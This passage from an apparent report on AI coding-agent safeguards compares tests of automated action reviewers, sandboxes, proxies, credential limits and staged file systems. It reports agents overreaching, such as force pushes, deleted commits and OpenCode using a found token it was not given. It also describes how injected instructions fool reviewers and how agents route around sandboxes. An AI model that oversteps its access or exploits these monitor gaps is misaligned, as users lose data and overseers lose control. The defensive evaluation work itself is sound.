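Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their own reviewers. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, and commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs. Two academic groups ran their own tests of auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Result |
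|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode on 52 cases of overreach from real sessions | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | Auto-review on synthetic overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |
| Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Auto mode on synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |
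| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Complete agents facing 72 prompt injections, ten times each | No attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode; 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review |
| Ji and colleagues, independent | Auto mode on ambiguous requests | Missed 81.0% |
| Sharma and colleagues, independent | Auto mode on the actions needed for 581 attacks | Would have allowed 74 attacks (12.7%) |

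The results differ so much mainly because the tests asked different questions. None of them gives a general miss rate for everyday use.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's 52 cases are the closest to ordinary work, because an employee had refused each action at the time or somebody had flagged it later. The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine missed cases, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

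In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. The second stage made this kind of mistake more often. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of safe actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%.

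At these rates, an automated reviewer would let through about 4 dangerous actions a year and block about 100 safe ones for the developer with 25 dangerous prompts among 25,000. It would do somewhat worse than a user who blocks 89% of dangerous actions and far better than one who blocks 13.6%. Anthropic similarly called auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

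OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers prompt injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate was 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. To check for false alarms, OpenAI looked at real requests that its own users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1%. Users may have approved some of the other 0.9% by mistake, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower than 0.9%.

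### Attacks before and after changes

Apollo's two-week test was designed to improve auto mode as well as measure it. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then ran the test again with a second set of attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

On that second set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% combines both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had worked on. If the miss rate on the unseen set had also started at 12%, these results would have brought it down to almost 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to unseen attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether its changes made the reviewer block more safe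 actions. It warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate for normal use.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs tested whole agents, not only their reviewers. An attack succeeded if it led to irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Auto mode contributed little to this strong result, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without a reviewer. In bypass mode, which switches the reviewer off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

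The test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, even though OpenAI did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) with full access and no reviewer, and to 42 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Auto-review and the sandbox it works with therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so they are less informative than 720 different attacks. None succeeded against Claude, but as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still work. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker would develop new ones against the current model and its reviewer. The agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review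 by the time the results came out.

### Ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up old files without saying which ones. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged each one against the correct answer for that task. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

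Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer never checks. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved an equivalent effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder because users can review and reverse them with version control. That works for source code, but restoring a file doesn't undo what another system did after reading it.

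The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It allowed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and 68.1% of the others, wrongly blocking the remaining 31.9%. On these tasks, its approval was almost no evidence that an action was within the user's request. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They ran the test in April, and Anthropic has since added many rules, so the reviewer may now do better. But as of November it still didn't check most edits in the project folder.

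### Access that a task doesn't need

Sharma and colleagues instead tested what a reviewer would allow, including actions no agent had yet requested. They started with 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks from AgentDojo, an existing security benchmark. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's rent payment to the new amount. The researchers then generated other actions the agent could take at each point, such as checking the bank balance or redirecting a different payment to an attacker, and recorded which ones the reviewer allowed.

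Each system's score is the share of unneeded actions it allowed, with harmful and irreversible actions given more weight. A system that allowed everything would score 1. Auto mode scored 0.30, while four research systems scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Three of those four draw up a policy or program for each task and check actions against it, whereas auto mode judges each action as it comes up.

The stricter systems also disrupted legitimate work more. Auto mode refused between 4 and 8 of 316 actions the agent was entitled to take. With the same underlying model, the others refused between 17 and 102. The agent's task completion rate fell only from 92.4% to 89.0% with auto mode, but by up to 46 percentage points with the most disruptive system.

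Some of the actions auto mode allowed were harmless, such as the balance check. Auto mode is designed to block destructive actions and data leaks, not to limit an agent to the bare minimum. Office and banking tasks also differ somewhat from the coding work it was built for. The researchers' labels are also uncertain, because the benchmark could confirm only 27% of them.

The 74 attacks that auto mode would have allowed don't contradict Trajectory Labs' result. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reviewer would stop an agent that obeyed the hidden instructions. They didn't test whether the agent would obey them, and Trajectory Labs found that Claude almost never did. Together, the two tests suggest that Claude Code's protection against prompt injection depends heavily on the model, and that the reviewer would be a less dependable backup if the model failed.

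### Neither friction nor a boundary

An automated reviewer doesn't depend on the user's attention, so it isn't a friction control. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. It also sits outside the agent, so the agent can't simply ignore it. If Anthropic's servers return no verdict on an action due for review, Claude Code refuses the action, as a security boundary should.

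But a security boundary also has to check every access of a given kind and apply the policy every time. Auto mode doesn't check most edits inside the project, and neither reviewer can follow what a program does after it starts, as the `cargo build` example showed. Auto mode's decisions also vary, whereas a sandbox that hides a key hides it every time. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical input, auto mode changed its decision on more than 4% of the actions.

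An automated reviewer's mistakes may also be more alike than people's. If one user carelessly approves an action, the damage is usually limited to what that user can access, but an attack that fools the reviewer could work against many of the people who use it.

An automated reviewer therefore makes most sense as a replacement for the permission prompt, with limits on what the agent can reach still in place. Codex is designed to combine the two. OpenAI also runs its own long-lived agents with Auto-review, sandboxing, separate agent identities and monitoring.

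Anthropic's advice on auto mode has become less strict. In March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but by September its documentation said that auto mode needed no isolation and described a sandbox or container as extra protection. The published miss rates don't support relying on the reviewer alone when an agent can reach something irreplaceable. The risk is greater when nobody is present. Soldani points out that a scheduled job can run with every credential connected to the account while a model, not a person, approves its actions.

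### The 11% that gets through

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he objects to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker can look for the cases a reviewer misses. For example, he doubts that any reviewer could recognise a malicious package when a project's own instructions present it as part of the normal setup.

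Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Sharma and colleagues' test appeared the following month and gave him some reason for caution, although it didn't measure how often complete attacks succeed. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic compares auto mode with what users do now, and by that standard missing 11% is far better than missing 86%. Willison compares it with an agent that can't reach anything valuable. Both comparisons are fair, and a user can act on both by turning on auto mode and removing access the agent doesn't need.

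### Can a model stand in for the user?

Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that no model can fully replace human participation. They gave five reasons:

- Users' requests are imprecise, so a model that checks actions against them is working from an unreliable standard.
- Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, and a better model can't supply them.
- An attacker who can manipulate an agent may be able to manipulate the model that guards it.
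- A rule that a person writes states their intent directly, while a model has to infer it.
- None of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent.

The last reason no longer holds, because Wang and colleagues treated the companies' choices as evidence of what works, and the companies have since chosen differently. The survey describes the market as of April 2026 and includes both Claude Code and Codex. Auto mode was already available as a preview then, and Auto-review came out that month. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan. These products don't rely on a model alone, since they keep user-written rules and can still return decisions to the user. Adoption was never strong evidence in either direction, because companies also choose controls that customers find convenient.

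The evidence supports the first two reasons better. Ji and colleagues' results show how badly a reviewer can do when a request doesn't state its limits, and most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. Wang and colleagues expect this problem to remain as models improve. A more capable reviewer might at least recognise that it lacks information and ask the user.

Anthropic has partly addressed the third reason by withholding tool results from the reviewer, though an attacker can still influence the actions it judges. OpenAI's reviewer does receive tool results. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

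The fourth reason holds for firm rules but not for permission prompts, which Wang and colleagues also count as direct expressions of intent. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules prompted them about. Users still have to supply the intent, but they can often do so better by setting limits before the work starts than by answering prompts during it.

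For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves instead of relying on auto mode. They can switch to manual mode for that work, or write an ask rule so that certain commands bring up a prompt even in auto mode. But an ask rule matches the text of a command, so if the agent writes the command differently, the decision may go to the automated reviewer instead.

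## Enforced limits: how they work and what tests of them found

A rule that matches the wording of a command can miss the same action written another way. Enforced limits apply regardless of wording, because they take effect later, when a program tries to open a file, contact a server or use an account. They can be applied through the operating system, the agent's route to the network, the credentials it receives or the service it contacts. Some research systems also attach limits to the data itself.

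### Sandboxes on the user's machine

Linux offers several ways to build a sandbox. Landlock lets a program give up access to chosen files, and the restriction also applies to anything the program starts. Bubblewrap starts a program that can reach only part of the file system. A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own complete environment. macOS has a built-in sandboxing system called Seatbelt, which Chrome also uses, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*.

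*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex on Linux combined Landlock, which limited where agents could write, with seccomp, which blocked network access by filtering requests to the kernel.

In all of these sandboxes, the operating system enforces the limits while programs run, so the malicious script in the `cargo build` example has the same limits as the command that started it. But the operating system has no information about what the user wanted. If the policy lets an agent write to the project folder, the agent can overwrite every file there with nonsense.

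A sandbox covers only the programs that run inside it. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the built-in file and web tools, which follow permission rules. It also leaves out hooks and local MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other tools), which run with the user's full access. Anthropic tells people who want one boundary around all of these to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program it supplies.

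Users can normally turn a sandbox off, and some agents can ask to leave it. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user decides whether to allow the retry in manual mode, and the automated reviewer decides in auto mode. In bypass mode, the retry runs without a prompt. A matching allow rule also approves the retry, so someone who allowed a routine command months ago may have given that command full access without realising. A stricter setting turns off retries outside the sandbox.

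### Which agents start with a sandbox

The table shows whether seven agents sandbox shell commands by default. The entries for Claude Code, Codex and Zed (a code editor with a built-in agent) come from their makers. The other four come from a comparison that Zhong and colleagues made around March 2026, so they may be out of date.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Limits writes to the workspace, blocks network access and asks before going further |
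| Cursor | On | Blocks network access and offers to rerun failed commands outside |
| Zed | On | Blocks network access, writes outside the project and writes to its Git history |
| Claude Code | Off | When on, limits writes to the project and temporary folders and asks about new websites |
| Copilot in VS Code | Off | Uses Bubblewrap when on |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Uses Docker when on |
| OpenCode | None | |

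Users can remove the sandbox even where it is on. Codex has a profile that removes it. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends this profile only when someone intends to give such broad access.

Zed also protects a project's Git history. This limit would have stopped the agent in one of the incident reports from destroying 76 commits. However, an agent can't commit its own work to Git while the limit is on.

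The defaults also determine what happens when a sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox is on but can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, commands run without it unless someone has chosen a stricter setting. If the sandbox is meant to be a security boundary, commands should not run when it fails to start. Anthropic's documentation includes a quick test in which the agent tries to create a file where the sandbox should block it. The test is worth running because commands usually look the same to the user with or without a sandbox.

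Many other protections are off by default. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, looked for ten kinds of security setting in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 settings, of which 109 were off by default. However, 30 of the 205 are modes that skip approval, which are safer off. Of the remaining 175 protections, 83 (47%) were off by default. For closed-source products, the researchers couldn't settle 53% of cases from the available evidence.

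Vendors promote sandboxes partly as a way to reduce permission prompts. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026), Cursor says sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure doesn't measure safety, and a looser sandbox would reduce prompts even further.

### Network proxies

According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their requests. The proxy checks each requested website against a list of permitted ones. If the list for `cargo build` contained only the sites that supply Rust packages, the build could download its dependencies, but a malicious script inside it couldn't contact an attacker's server.

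Anthropic said in an earlier version of its documentation that the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. Such a proxy can check which website a program contacts but not what it sends there, so a program could still send stolen secrets to a permitted site that accepts uploads. Organisations that need to inspect the traffic can use their own proxy.

Users can add websites to Claude Code's list, often by answering a prompt, so this boundary partly depends on their attention. Administrators can lock the list, but the lock doesn't cover commands that run outside the sandbox.

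### Credentials an agent never holds

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how this works when Claude Code on the web uploads changes to GitHub. The proxy checks that the upload goes to the branch chosen for the session, then attaches the access token and forwards the request. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes for agents, offers a similar way to add credentials after a request leaves the sandbox.

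A malicious build script can't steal a token it can't access, but it can still send any request the proxy permits, though only while it is running. If a token leaks, a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. For agents on a user's own machine, Claude Code has a setting that hides listed credential files from sandboxed commands and removes listed keys from their environment (the values a program receives when it starts).

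When a service receives a token, it checks whether the token is valid and covers the request, but it can't verify that the request is what the user wants. Whoever issues the tokens can widen their scope, and the agent can also get around the limit if anyone leaves a more powerful token within its reach.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested agents by giving them a token that didn't work for the job and leaving a more powerful one in a file they didn't need. In 10 of 15 runs, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, tried to use a token it had found. Claude Code and Codex never did.

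Dhuri also left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment by mistake. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys, but no agent used another company's key.

### Authorization at the service

A service can check every request it receives, including requests from a stolen laptop or an agent in bypass mode. In the part of Dhuri's study with no other barrier, agents sent forbidden requests to a simulated service in 7 of 45 runs. The service refused them in 3 of those runs. In another, it accepted a request through an old route that the documentation marked "do not use", because no rule on the server enforced that instruction.

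The service's administrators can turn these checks off, and an agent running under an administrator's account may be able to as well. The service also can't detect a mistake if the user has permission for the action. If a developer is allowed to delete customer records, an agent with the same permissions could delete the wrong ones.

### Tracking where data came from

The limits described so far mostly check each access separately, but a series of permitted steps can still break the user's instructions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent is allowed to read the raw invoices and to email the auditor, but not to email the invoices to the auditor.

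Information flow control addresses this by labelling data and keeping the label when a program copies or combines it. A common rule lets public data go to private destinations but stops private data from going to public ones. In the invoice case, the attachment would inherit a label such as "internal only" from the invoices, and the system would block any attempt to send it outside the company, whatever its file name.

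Michael and Roesner discuss CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that underlie later work. CaMeL uses separate models to read untrusted text and to plan the agent's actions. FIDES tracks labels. In both designs, the policies are built into the system and are the same for every user. PRUDENTIA, a later system, extends FIDES by letting users override the default policy. Another later system, GAAP, analyses how data flows through the code an agent writes to do its task. It also stores users' decisions and applies them to later requests.

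These systems depend on correct labels. Michael and Roesner found that users could often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Labels also don't help when all the data is trustworthy and the agent deletes the wrong folder. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 offered users data labels, although 16 offered limits on scope, such as permitted folders. They think the main obstacle is that people don't naturally think about their data in terms of labels and levels of trust.

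### A rules file beside a gate

Dhuri's main question was whether a rules file acts as a control or only as advice. Four agents did ordinary programming tasks with a 278-word rules file, without it, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) also faced four boundaries, with 15 runs per boundary in each condition. For these runs, Dhuri added a rule about the boundary to the rules file, bringing it to 292 to 310 words.

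At each boundary, the agent had an opportunity to do something it shouldn't:

- use a forbidden route after the service had refused a request
- take a destructive shortcut
- follow an instruction planted in material it had to read
- install an unnecessary package that a file in the repository recommended

Permission prompts were off. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the simulated service, with a fixed list of forbidden requests for each task. Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and all five were OpenCode runs. The gate blocked all 11 requests, seven of which came from a single run. Without the gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs, two by Codex and two by OpenCode.

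These results can't show whether the rules file changed what agents did at the boundaries. Dhuri planned to test agents with and without the rules file, both with and without the gate. Because of an error in the study's script, both groups always had the gate at the first three boundaries, and only agents with the neutral file ran without the gate. No agent behind the gate could cross, so the crossing rate was zero in both groups regardless of the file's effect.

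Attempts are the next best evidence. Agents made forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, a difference too small to show whether the file had an effect. Comparing the combined 5 in 90 with 4 in 60 doesn't show what the gate changed either, because the first figure counts attempts, the second counts successes, and the runs used different files. The planted package never had a gate, so it allowed a fair comparison between runs with the rules file and runs with no file, but no agent installed it in either case.

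The clearest sign that the rules file may have had an effect is how often OpenCode tried to use a token it had found. It did so in all five runs with no file, four of five with the neutral file and one of five with the rules file, which told agents not to use credentials they hadn't received for the task. The difference is large, but it comes from one agent with five runs per condition, and it is one of many measures in the study. In the one run where OpenCode broke the rule, the gate stopped the request.

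The rules file also caused problems in ordinary programming. One line required an idempotency key, a code that lets a service recognise a repeated request, wherever a program might receive the same request twice. Codex added this requirement where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex's interpretation was defensible, because the file also required the strictest reading of any unclear requirement. The same text can therefore lead agents to behave differently, whereas a gate applies the same rule to all of them.

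A gate works only for actions that somebody can list in advance. Dhuri could list them because the tasks were small and artificial. A company could probably list its most dangerous database operations, but not every mistake an agent might make.

### Changes that wait for the user

YoloFS, the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, also protects against mistakes that nobody predicted. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate staging area, so the original files stay the same until the user commits the changes. The agent sees the changed versions and can keep working. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit.

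Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 jobs in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a code formatter also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten jobs and asked the user before going ahead in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

In the remaining three jobs, Claude Code accepted the damage as part of the work. One script copied a program's source code to another folder for release and then deleted the original, and the agent mistook the deletion for a normal step. YoloFS had only staged the deletion, so a user could still have rejected it.

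No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how often they would have caught the damage when reviewing the changes. One review at the end demands less attention than dozens of prompts, but someone skimming a long list of changed files could miss an important deletion. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier for the agent to notice than in a large project.

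In a second test, agents carried out 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success. But Codex needed equally few interruptions with an ordinary sandbox, so the main advantage of YoloFS over a sandbox is that users can inspect and undo changes. A program answered "allow" to every prompt, so this test measured how often agents asked, not how well people would have answered.

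Undo can restore a deleted file because the original still exists, but it can't remove a leaked secret from someone else's computer. Cancelling a stolen key after discovering the theft doesn't reverse what the thief has already done with it. For this reason, YoloFS can stop a program before it reads a sensitive file. For any file or folder, users can set a rule that allows access, denies it, permits reading only, or asks about some or all uses.

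YoloFS also can't undo a sent email or a payment. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could apply the same principles by showing an agent's effects, making them reversible where possible and requiring permission for those that aren't.

### The same controls on and off

Zhu and colleagues measured how much individual controls reduce harm and how much useful work they block. They gave six harnesses 23 programming tasks in which files, tools or online services contained malicious or misleading material. Where a control could be on or off, they ran each task ten times with each setting. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2. Separate checks measured how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's aims it carried out.

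| Control | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
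| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Filter for prompt injections | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The rows are not a ranking. Each control was tested on its own two to four tasks, with attacks chosen for it, so different attacks could change the order. For example, the list of forbidden commands did well against these attacks, but no such list can anticipate every harmful command. The percentages come from tasks full of planted attacks, so they are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

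Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks, and almost all the legitimate work it blocked needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install packages from the internet, and the same installation secretly sent data to an attacker. Blocking the network prevented both the installation and the leak. A policy that allowed access only to the package site might have stopped the leak while letting the installation finish, but the benchmark didn't compare the two policies.

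The average for file paths combines very different results from different products. Turning the limit on cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, where the setting was its operating-system sandbox, and from 90% to zero in a harness called gptme. In Claude Code, attack success was 97.5% with the setting on or off, and in Qwen Code it barely changed. Buyers therefore can't judge how much protection a product gives just from seeing "path restrictions" on its feature list.

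Gemini CLI had a similar problem with untrusted projects. It refused to start in an untrusted folder, which accounted for the whole 20-point loss of completed work. The other four harnesses in that comparison completed all the legitimate work and still reduced attack success from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Zhu and colleagues also compared bypass mode with approval by a second model. Attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time in bypass mode and 29.2% with the second model, but it also reduced completed work from 95.4% to 77.1%. No people approved or refused anything, so the comparison doesn't show how well permission prompts work with users.

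### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to write the policy behind every enforced limit. In their review of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner divide setting and enforcing a policy into three steps: users state what they want, the system turns that into internal rules, and a mechanism enforces the rules. Three common aims were to ask little of the user, to express policies in a formal language that a computer can check, and to enforce them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same result.

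None of the 21 proposals fully achieves low user effort, deterministic enforcement and formal policies together. Twelve keep the user's effort low. Five of those also enforce their rules deterministically and two have formal policies, but none of the twelve has both. AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest to achieving all three, but AC4A does not give a full formal definition of its policies, and PRUDENTIA relies heavily on asking the user.

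Part of the difficulty is in the second step. If users describe their wishes in ordinary language, or don't describe them at all, a model usually has to write the rules. Deterministic enforcement then applies the model's mistakes as reliably as its correct rules. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically written rules included only about 71% of the necessary restrictions. Users could write formal rules themselves, but few know how.

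Michael and Roesner think a system could achieve all three aims, since some proposals already combine two. They also found that no proposal had proved its enforcement software correct. They recommend verifying that software first because it is only a small part of an agent and so easier to verify than the rest. Anderson's panel asked for something similar in a reference monitor.

### When limits get in the way

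People may turn off a limit that blocks necessary work, as some users did in the 41 reports of ill-fitting sandboxes. Anthropic lists requests to get around an annoying check as a kind of user misuse that its products have to contain. A limit that stays on can still allow harm. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the attacker achieved half of its aims even when agents could use only commands from an approved list.

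Organisations can keep developers from turning limits off. In Claude Code, administrators can require the sandbox and stop the program from starting without it or retrying commands outside it. Settings in a project's files then can't loosen the sandbox. OpenAI applies central settings and network policies to its employees' Codex agents and logs what the agents do.

Central control keeps a limit on, but the limit may still block necessary work. A developer who can't build a program because of it will need an administrator's help, and may switch to another tool if that takes too long. But the administrator has more time to consider an exception than someone answering a prompt in the middle of a task, and can fix the problem for everyone at once.

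Limits can also change while the agent works. If a build tool needs one more folder, Anthropic recommends adding it to the sandbox's policy rather than running the tool outside the sandbox. Claude Code applies the change to the current session. The underlying mechanisms are less flexible. Landlock can tighten a running program's limits but can't relax them. Docker and Bubblewrap fix the visible folders when a program starts, so changing them requires restarting the program. YoloFS, by contrast, can pause a program while the user decides and then let it continue.

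Users also need to be able to take access back. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let people change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. When the researchers tried Claude Cowork in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. The session still had that access when the user returned to it later. Access that expired at the end of a task would avoid this problem.

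Adaptive limits bring back some prompts, and users may still approve them carelessly. But a careless approval does less harm, because it gives access to one folder or website rather than everything the user can reach.

An agent that is allowed to edit a project can damage it without exceeding its limits, because file permissions can't allow good edits while blocking bad ones. Staged changes and protected backups let the user repair the damage afterwards. They don't help with permitted actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a message to a customer. Those still need someone's approval in advance, although irreversible actions appeared to be rare in Anthropic's study of agents built by other companies.
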